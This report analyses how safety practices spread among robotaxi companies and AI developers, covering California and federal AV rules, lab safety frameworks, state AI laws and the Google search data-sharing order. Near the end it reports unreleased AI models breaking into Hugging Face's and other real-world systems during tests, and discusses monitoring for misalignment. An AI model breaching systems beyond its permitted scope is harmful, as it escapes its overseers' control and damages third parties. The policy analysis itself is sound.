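On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the employee assigned to supervise it was looking at a phone.

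Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the company stopped testing everywhere for nine months. It resumed testing with two employees in each car and the emergency braking switched on. In 2019 Uber published a framework for its safety case, and at the end of 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a competitor. Toyota and Nvidia also paused their tests after the crash. Waymo kept testing and launched a paid service near Phoenix in December 2018.

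In August 2023, days after California allowed Cruise to run a paid service around the clock, its cars blocked emergency workers, and one collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). On October 2 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet.

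The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise had allegedly paused its video before the part that showed the dragging. It later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay $500,000. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024. Waymo, its main rival in San Francisco, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025.

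Cruise's millions of driverless miles did not protect it. Liability mattered much less than licensing. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, a small fraction of the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

There is less evidence that either crash changed how rivals behaved. They may have become more careful without announcing it, but there is no good evidence that Waymo changed its precautions after either crash. Both times, a competitor eventually left the market, so licensing can strengthen an incumbent by removing companies that fail.

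### How the disengagement count became a ranking

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements every year. A disengagement counted if the technology failed, or if safety required the test driver to take over immediately. In a car with nobody at the wheel, it counted if safety required switching the system off. Companies did not report disengagements that happened in simulation, on private tracks or in other states.

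The reports named each company and gave its test mileage and number of disengagements, so anyone could calculate its miles per disengagement. For years this was the only official figure that covered most of the leading companies in the same form, and newspapers used it to rank them. In 2019, Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with 13,219 and Cruise with 12,221.

But Baidu had only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, whereas Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million. With so few events, chance alone means Baidu's true rate could have been anywhere from one disengagement per 8,000 miles to one per 49,000.

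Companies also counted disengagements differently. Apple reported about one per mile for all of 2018. In July of that year it began to count only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to an accident or a traffic violation, and on that basis it had about one every 2,000 miles.

Suppose two companies, A and B, have equally good software. Each needs a takeover once every 1,000 miles on city streets and once every 10,000 miles on motorways. Both drive 100,000 miles, but A tests mainly in the city and B mainly on motorways. In the last row, B also replays each takeover in simulation and reports only the quarter in which the car would otherwise have crashed or broken the law.

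| Company | City miles | Motorway miles | Takeovers | Reported disengagements | Miles per reported disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 20,000 | 82 | 82 | 1,220 |
| B | 20,000 | 80,000 | 28 | 28 | 3,571 |
| B, with the narrower count | 20,000 | 80,000 | 28 | 7 | 14,286 |

B's easier routes make its score nearly three times as good as A's, and the narrower count makes it nearly twelve times as good. The rule allowed such differences because each company had to judge whether safety had required a takeover.

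The ranking also penalized caution. A company that told its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble reported more disengagements than one that told them to wait. A company that tested on difficult streets because they produced more useful training data also ranked worse.

Driverless commercial service was exempt, so when Waymo moved cars from testing to paid service, their miles no longer counted in the ranking. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) gives the most recent annual figures, which are probably the last. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, nearly half of them with no driver. The DMV added that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", although people had used them that way for a decade.

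### What California's companies now have to report

New rules, approved on April 28, 2026, replace disengagement reports with several narrower measures.

| What companies report | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Testing and commercial service |
| Immobilised cars | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and commercial service |
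| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles travelled | All miles | Testing and commercial service |
| Crashes | The same crashes, in the same format, as in federal reports | Testing and commercial service |

The biggest change is that most of the measures now cover commercial service, and therefore most of Waymo's driving. Companies have less freedom to decide what counts as hard braking, because sensors can measure it. But a company's choice of routes still affects the number of hard-braking events, and the DMV will not receive hard-braking reports from commercial fleets.

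Other definitions leave gaps. If a test driver grabs the wheel because the software has misjudged a cyclist, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The definition of an immobilised car may also exclude serious disruption. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. But according to the California State Assembly, the cars eventually completed their trips. A car that waits ten minutes and then drives away by itself doesn't seem to count as immobilised.

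Companies must also test in stages. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires at least 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to run ordinary cars commercially. Heavy lorries need 500,000 miles at each stage. The DMV also requires a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

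The DMV can now restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or speed without withdrawing the permit. Police can send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, although the notice carries no specified penalty, according to the Assembly's briefing. Companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of a closed emergency zone within two minutes. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, complained that the draft relied on companies to certify that they could meet the 30-second limit, and asked for monthly figures on their actual response times.

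### Where California got its rules

The DMV's new enforcement powers resulted from the Cruise case. In 2023, the DMV wanted Cruise to run a smaller fleet but had to rely on the company's consent. Now it can order a reduction. The rules on emergency workers implement a 2024 law that California passed after San Francisco's public safety officials complained. Both examples support the view that accidents and disruption shape the rules.

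Other parts of the rules came from existing standards. The California DMV aligned its definitions with those of SAE International, an engineering standards body, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). It took the format for crash reports from the federal government.

The safety case is older than the self-driving industry. Britain required offshore oil companies to write safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Uber published a framework for self-driving safety cases in 2019, after its fatal crash. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for them, appeared in 2020, and Waymo described its own approach in 2023. Waymo therefore didn't originate the practice, although a company that already had a safety case could comply more cheaply than one without.

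The DMV also set its own requirements for a safety case rather than simply adopting UL 4600. The safety case has to cover at least 14 areas, and some companies and other commenters objected that this went further than UL 4600's definition, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The DMV rejected the objection but changed some of the wording in response to comments. It removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because companies have to keep refining one, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026).

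Of the DMV's rules, staged testing most resembles what Waymo already did. Waymo tested with safety drivers, then without them, and then opened a commercial service. Cruise followed the same steps, so the DMV probably turned common industry practice into law rather than copying one company. The rules may not last in their present form, since a trade union has promised to sue and some state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

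### Who could prove safety with miles alone

California could have demanded statistical proof instead of a safety case. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving such proof would require for deaths. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. As in the earlier example of 300 million crash-free miles, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers (e^(−0.0109 × 275) ≈ 0.05). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

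One death doesn't make the proof impossible, but it makes it much longer. The same method gives these totals:

| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Such a test would strongly favour Waymo, which passed 275 million driverless miles in July 2026. At its best weekly pace up to mid-October, Tesla's driverless fleet would need about nine and a half years to cover that distance. A new company would have to drive unproven cars hundreds of millions of miles on public roads to gather the evidence, which defeats the purpose of testing before release.

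Even Waymo might not pass yet. Companies had reported two deaths in crashes involving self-driving cars since 2021, according to the Assembly's June 2026 briefing. If a test counted every death regardless of fault, and both deaths had occurred in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, the company would need 578 million miles to pass. At its spring pace, it would reach that total around the start of 2028.

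California's minimum of 50,000 miles per stage is small by comparison. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in a little over two hours, and an entrant with 20 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would need 25 days. But this is far too few miles to show how often a car would kill someone. A car 100 times as deadly as a human driver would have about a 90% chance of completing both stages, 100,000 miles in all, without a death.

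Entrants must therefore provide most of their proof in the safety case, where they can use simulation and closed-track tests. California's approach lets them enter the market without matching Waymo's mileage. Waymo could still influence what counts as good evidence, because the DMV decides whether an application is "sufficient" and the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". If Waymo submits the first thorough safety case, officials may judge later ones against it, but it is too early to tell.

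### Federal crash reports

No federal standard covers how well self-driving software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has encouraged companies to publish safety assessments for nearly a decade. After Uber's fatal crash, investigators recommended requiring them from companies that test on public roads, but NHTSA kept them voluntary. Inside Global Tech reports that companies have mostly submitted general descriptions of their products, so a standard format evidently doesn't produce useful disclosure if nobody checks the contents.

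Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes involving driverless cars or advanced driver assistance. Before that, it often learned about these crashes from the news. In June 2025, the agency narrowed the order to exclude crashes that had seldom needed a follow-up. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), it received reports of 517 crashes involving self-driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance in the rest of that year. From June 2025 to July 2026, its follow-up helped to open seven investigations and prompted seven recalls.

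The order applies to both large and small companies, and NHTSA publishes the crash reports, so companies can learn from their competitors' accidents. But the order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars. California's new mileage figures should help outsiders calculate crash rates there.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It has also withdrawn a proposal for a separate voluntary reporting and disclosure programme, saying that newer initiatives served its aims better, according to the law firm Venable's newsletter *The On-Ramp* (2026).

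### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too soon after stopping for school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to a software release dated August 20, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo had also programmed its cars not to obstruct buses, and with the new predictions a stopped car sometimes calculated that it was in the school bus's way and drove on.

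Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, and by November 17 Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected cars. Waymo reported 12 police citations and no collisions. The fleet's data helped Waymo find and correct the fault within eight weeks, but the system of regular updates that delivered the fix had also put the fault into every car.

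Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by then or soon afterwards, and it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo filed the recall on December 10.

The violations continued on January 12, 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB. Better software might have made the query unnecessary, but the assistant made the immediate mistake,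 so Waymo's safety depends on its remote staff as well as its driving data.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the police can only cite violations that someone has recorded.

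Waymo has recalled its software for other faults too. Some cars slowed down for standing water on faster roads and then drove into it, so Waymo tightened its weather limits. Others could enter closed motorway construction zones and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted motorway driving. It used both measures until it had permanent fixes, according to NHTSA recall notices.

These limits on use are costly, so they are the kind of safeguard rivals have least reason to copy. Public oversight can impose them on the market leader, but a recall binds only the company that files it. Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, did not have to adopt Waymo's weather limits or change how their own cars respond to school buses.

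### Turning one company's faults into tests for all

In March 2026, NHTSA began work on a federal performance standard that would apply to every company. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants to identify the "behavioral competencies" that a self-driving car must have, set a test for each, and finish before President Trump's term ends. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links the effort to recent failures, including Waymo's with school buses and construction zones.

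If the final tests include those situations, Waymo's mistakes will have influenced the standard. Waymo drives the most driverless miles, so it is likely to encounter many rare problems first, and public investigations show regulators what to test. A less experienced company would then have to pass tests based on problems its own cars may never have encountered.

American law requires such standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can tell in advance whether its car complies. This probably favours new entrants, since a car can pass a closed-track test without a long record on public roads. But if companies know exactly how the school-bus test works, they can train their cars to pass it, and those cars can still fail when a bus has a different shape or its stop arm is partly hidden.

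A safety case can cover more situations, but its quality depends on judgement. A United Nations regulation, adopted with American support in June 2026, includes a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, and monitoring after release. The vote does not by itself change American law. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to help develop its standards, according to the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

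*A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), a letter from NACTO, an association of city transport officials, asks NHTSA to deal with stuck cars that emergency workers can't move quickly and to set out what it expects of remote assistance. NHTSA is updating its guidance on both subjects, but companies do not have to follow it.

### Zoox asks permission and Tesla does not

Zoox builds robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals, a design that conflicts with federal standards written for human drivers. The company first certified its own vehicles as compliant, and in 2022 NHTSA began investigating whether they were. In 2025 the agency gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations and closed the investigation. Zoox had to remove its claims of full compliance, according to Just Auto, a trade publication.

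On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption that lets it charge for rides, with up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Zoox still needs state and city approval, as ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) notes. The exemption covers eight standards, including those for mirrors, brakes and crash protection. NHTSA can change the operating conditions as the technology develops.

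The magazine Reason argues that Zoox, as the first company with a commercial exemption, has the advantages of an incumbent and could shape the rules for everyone. This is possible because later applicants may have to accept similar conditions. But Zoox had only 105 vehicles on public roads, far fewer than Waymo, which needs no exemption because its cars have steering wheels and pedals. Zoox could therefore become the model for exemptions without leading the market or having the most data.

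The decision also exposed a large gap in federal oversight. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA as writing that driving software has no performance requirements, and that the agency has no authority to demand safer software when it decides on an exemption. NHTSA can check that a car without a brake pedal stops within the required distance, but no federal standard specifies when the software should brake.

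Rather than follow Zoox's example, Tesla certified its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, as compliant with every applicable standard. It began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit is meant to examine the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the car. The audit may force Tesla to change course, but it began only once the cars were carrying passengers.

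## AI laboratories: how safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, when chatbot developers, unlike robotaxi companies, needed no permit to release their products. Claude had been open to the public for about two months and had far fewer users than ChatGPT, which reached 100 million weekly users that autumn. Most leading developers, including OpenAI, have since published frameworks too, so the practice spread even though the market leader didn't start it.

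METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so the concept didn't start with deployment data either.

### The first three frameworks

Anthropic's policy grouped models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level had its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without them.

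OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023. It had the same basic structure but added a four-step rating, from low to critical, and a category for persuasion. In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third company to adopt a framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a blog post by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI. Google called its first version exploratory and planned to implement it fully in early 2025.

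Later versions of the frameworks contain written evidence of copying. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require one report on what a model can do and another on whether the safeguards are adequate. Six months later OpenAI, the developer of the most popular chatbot, adopted both reports, even though Anthropic had a small fraction of its users. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges the parallel with Anthropic, and another credits Meta's framework with helping to shape OpenAI's criteria for which risks to track.

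The companies also weakened their frameworks as they revised them. OpenAI's 2025 version dropped persuasion as a risk category and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next security standard had to stop, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

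Google, by contrast, tightened its framework on both subjects. It added harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, and strengthened its recommended protection against insiders in April 2026. The companies were clearly reading one another's documents, but they did not agree on how strict to be.

### Promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. Of the twelve companies with frameworks by late 2025, over half had announced them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

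Six of the twenty had published nothing by then, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind.

Most of the new frameworks covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, and many described similar tests. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the frameworks differed in how often companies would test, where companies set their thresholds and what they would do in an emergency. For example, some companies were prepared to delete a dangerous model, while others would only pause its development.

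Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion.

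| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that combined the best parts of the existing frameworks would score 54% overall, three times the median, so most companies had copied the idea of a framework without the best parts of other companies' versions. The gap is widest in governance, where no new science is needed. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven companies did not mention internal audits.

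The scores depend on what the researchers think a framework should contain, and some of the researchers had helped write the scheme they based their criteria on. The scores also measure companies' written promises, so a careful company with a brief document would score badly. Even so, the large differences between companies would be hard to explain if the industry had a common standard.

### The EU code of practice

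The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer can show that it meets them by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Meta refused to sign. Mistral signed, although it was one of the companies that had not published a framework after the Seoul summit.

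The code also requires a framework to be "state-of-the-art", which METR (2025) interprets as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. If the AI Office enforces this strictly, an improvement by a developer with few users could raise the requirement for every other company as much as an improvement by OpenAI could.

The code has already affected what OpenAI publishes. It requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets the EU code and California's law. The document covers harmful manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework. Google's decision to track manipulation had not led OpenAI to restore the category, so the code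 is probably the reason it returned.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have turned the publication of frameworks into a legal duty for large developers.

| Law | In force | Which developers must publish a framework | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Annual revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
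| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Commission an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

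Like companies, states copied the structure of one another's safety rules but argued over the expensive requirements. California's legislators weakened their bill before passing it by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing independent audits that would have begun in 2030. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2025 that would have let the attorney general block a model, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Illinois then added the audit requirement that California had dropped.

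California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague promise is harder to break. It may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary frameworks. They can set ambitious goals in the voluntary document with less risk of a fine, but can also abandon those goals more easily.

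The revenue threshold exempts most new entrants. A company with $400 million in revenue would not have to publish a framework under California's law even if its model were as capable as the leader's. The laws therefore standardize the practice among large companies but do not require it of the less cautious rivals described earlier if their revenue is below the threshold.

### What companies promise to do if a rival is careless

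A framework can also make one company's safeguards depend on another's. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a system with abilities it rates High or Critical and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the clause.

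Suppose a rival's model answers half of all requests for help with a cyberattack, while OpenAI's answers 1%. Attackers would already be using the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that raising its own rate to 20% would add little danger. Every other developer could make the same argument. If they all relaxed their safeguards and the rival then fixed its model, attackers would move to one of the others. Each decision would have looked nearly harmless, but together they would have made the danger much harder to remove.

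Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a looser version of the clause. When Google decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what similar models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if those models have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. Google can also accept security that only matches that of similar models. The framework omits OpenAI's promises to announce any reduction in its safeguards and to keep them stronger than the careless rival's.

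Anthropic made the biggest change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises to meet the industry-wide recommendations by itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if careful developers pause and others don't, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace".

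The July 2026 version, the latest METR lists, contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern highly capable models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it loses its lead.
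- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay its own models until it does.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model.

The first commitment fits the view that a company with a large lead can take the time to be careful, and the other two make imitation company policy. None of them requires a delay in the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

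Critics disagree about how serious the change is. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* prefers honesty about competitive limits to promises that a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Anthropic also added regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. GovAI hopes competitors will copy these reports, and the researcher who reviewed Google's latest framework suggested that Google do something similar.

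All three companies' frameworks now have clauses that take competitors' behaviour into account in some form. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards decline across the industry. Such clauses could also raise standards if a careful company moves first and the others can see what it has done. But a company can see whether a competitor's chatbot answers dangerous questions much more easily than it can see how well the competitor guards its models.

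### Whether companies follow their frameworks

The clearest test of a safety framework came in August 2026 with OpenAI's Astra model. Under the company's framework, a model with Critical cyber abilities can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

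OpenAI then paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run on August 18. OpenAI says the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. These are large sacrifices, so the framework and the security concerns behind it evidently influenced the company's decisions.

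It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed the rule exactly. Some Astra work continued, which the rule allowed only if the new controls were good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were. In 2025 OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. But on August 18 it was still planning the rewrite, and on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical under the existing framework.

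Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real-world systems during tests. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not been monitoring every training run that used tools. The incidents show that two of the first companies to adopt a safety framework, including the one with the highest score, could not always contain their models, though they don't prove that either company broke its framework.

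An earlier dispute shows how hard it can be to prove a violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore California's law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cybersecurity, and its framework requires safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use of a High model. OpenAI replied that this requirement applied only to models that can also act alone for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy in its description of the risk but not in the requirement, so both readings are possible.

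California has no audits to settle such questions. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Some companies are now inviting outside reviewers. Anthropic has promised a third-party review about once a year, though only of whether it followed its main procedures. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Outside reviews are better evidence than a company's own assurance, but the company still chooses the reviewers.

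### Why the frameworks spread

Market share explains little about who adopted a framework first or whose ideas others copied, but it may have mattered at the Seoul summit. OpenAI and Google had both adopted frameworks by then, and governments might have found it harder to get sixteen companies to sign if the only example had come from a small one.

Reputation probably mattered early on, because a company that warned about dangerous AI but had no plan for it would have looked careless to employees and officials. Staff moving between organisations may also have helped frameworks spread. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, as had METR's founder, Beth Barnes, so people at all three organisations had similar concerns before any of them published a framework. There is no good evidence that a particular employee carried the practice from one company to another.

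Government demand is the best-supported explanation for the spread of safety frameworks, at least after the first three. Nine of the twelve companies with frameworks published them after promising governments that they would, and several did so just before the deadline. The early frameworks also came under some government pressure, since the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies in autumn 2023. But the promise was voluntary, and six of the companies that made it had not kept it by late 2025. The others probably kept it because doing so required little of them.

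Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on computing that needs monitoring. At OpenAI's rate, monitoring would cost another $200 million. Ten people could write a framework in a year for perhaps $5 million. A rival that only wrote a framework could therefore gain most of the reputational benefit for a fortieth of the cost, as long as outsiders can't tell whether it follows the framework.

A data flywheel contributes little to this kind of safety practice. OpenAI's framework describes deployment experience as an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that new risks may require safeguards against harms that have never happened. A developer can learn from a billion conversations how people try to misuse today's model, but not what will happen the first time a model can design a new biological weapon.

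The history of frameworks shows that a practice can spread without a dominant originator, but not how much difference dominance would have made. There was only one sequence of events, and the companies watched one another and attended the same summits. If OpenAI had published first, its competitors might have copied more of the expensive safeguards, or they might have acted no differently. The state laws could eventually allow a comparison between developers just above $500 million in revenue and those just below it, although very few companies will be close to that line.

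## Data-sharing mandates and their effect on safety

Data-sharing mandates make companies hand over data, whereas the state laws on safety frameworks make them publish their policies. Some mandates cover data that improve products, such as search queries and clicks, and are meant to help rivals compete. Others cover reports of failures, such as crashes and security breaches, and are meant to prevent repeats. The two kinds can affect safety very differently, because a rival could use a leader's click data to win over the leader's customers without learning anything about the leader's accidents.

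### The US order against Google

Judge Mehta entered his final judgment in the Google search case on December 5, 2025. The judgment lasts six years. PPC Land, a trade publication, describes how a rival gets the data:

1. The rival applies to become a "qualified competitor". It has to keep data secure, plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to national security.
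2. A Technical Committee of five experts recommends whether to certify the company, which has to qualify again every year.
3. The committee and the governments that sued Google choose the privacy safeguards. These can include k-anonymity (releasing a record only if at least k people share the same details), less precise details and random noise.
4. Google supplies the data at marginal cost, which is what it costs to provide one more copy.

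The index data are a single snapshot that includes the address of each page in Google's index, when Google first found and last visited the page, and a spam score. A small search engine can use the data to decide which pages its own crawler should visit.

The user-side data record what people in the United States searched for and how they responded to the results. Google has to include the data behind two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed, but not the systems themselves. Rivals can also show Google's results for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year, and for a shrinking share over the next four years.

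Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules Google must ‘unwind’ exclusive contracts*. He banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. Google doesn't have to share its advertising data.

### The US appeals

Google appealed on January 16, 2026, and asked Mehta to postpone the data sharing until the appeal ended. Public Knowledge (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief against the delay. Mehta denied Google's request in May because sharing was "still months away", according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), so nobody could yet say what harm it would do. Google can ask again once a competitor is lined up to receive data, Perlman (2026) reports in *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing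 Duties*. There is no sign that any rival has received data yet.

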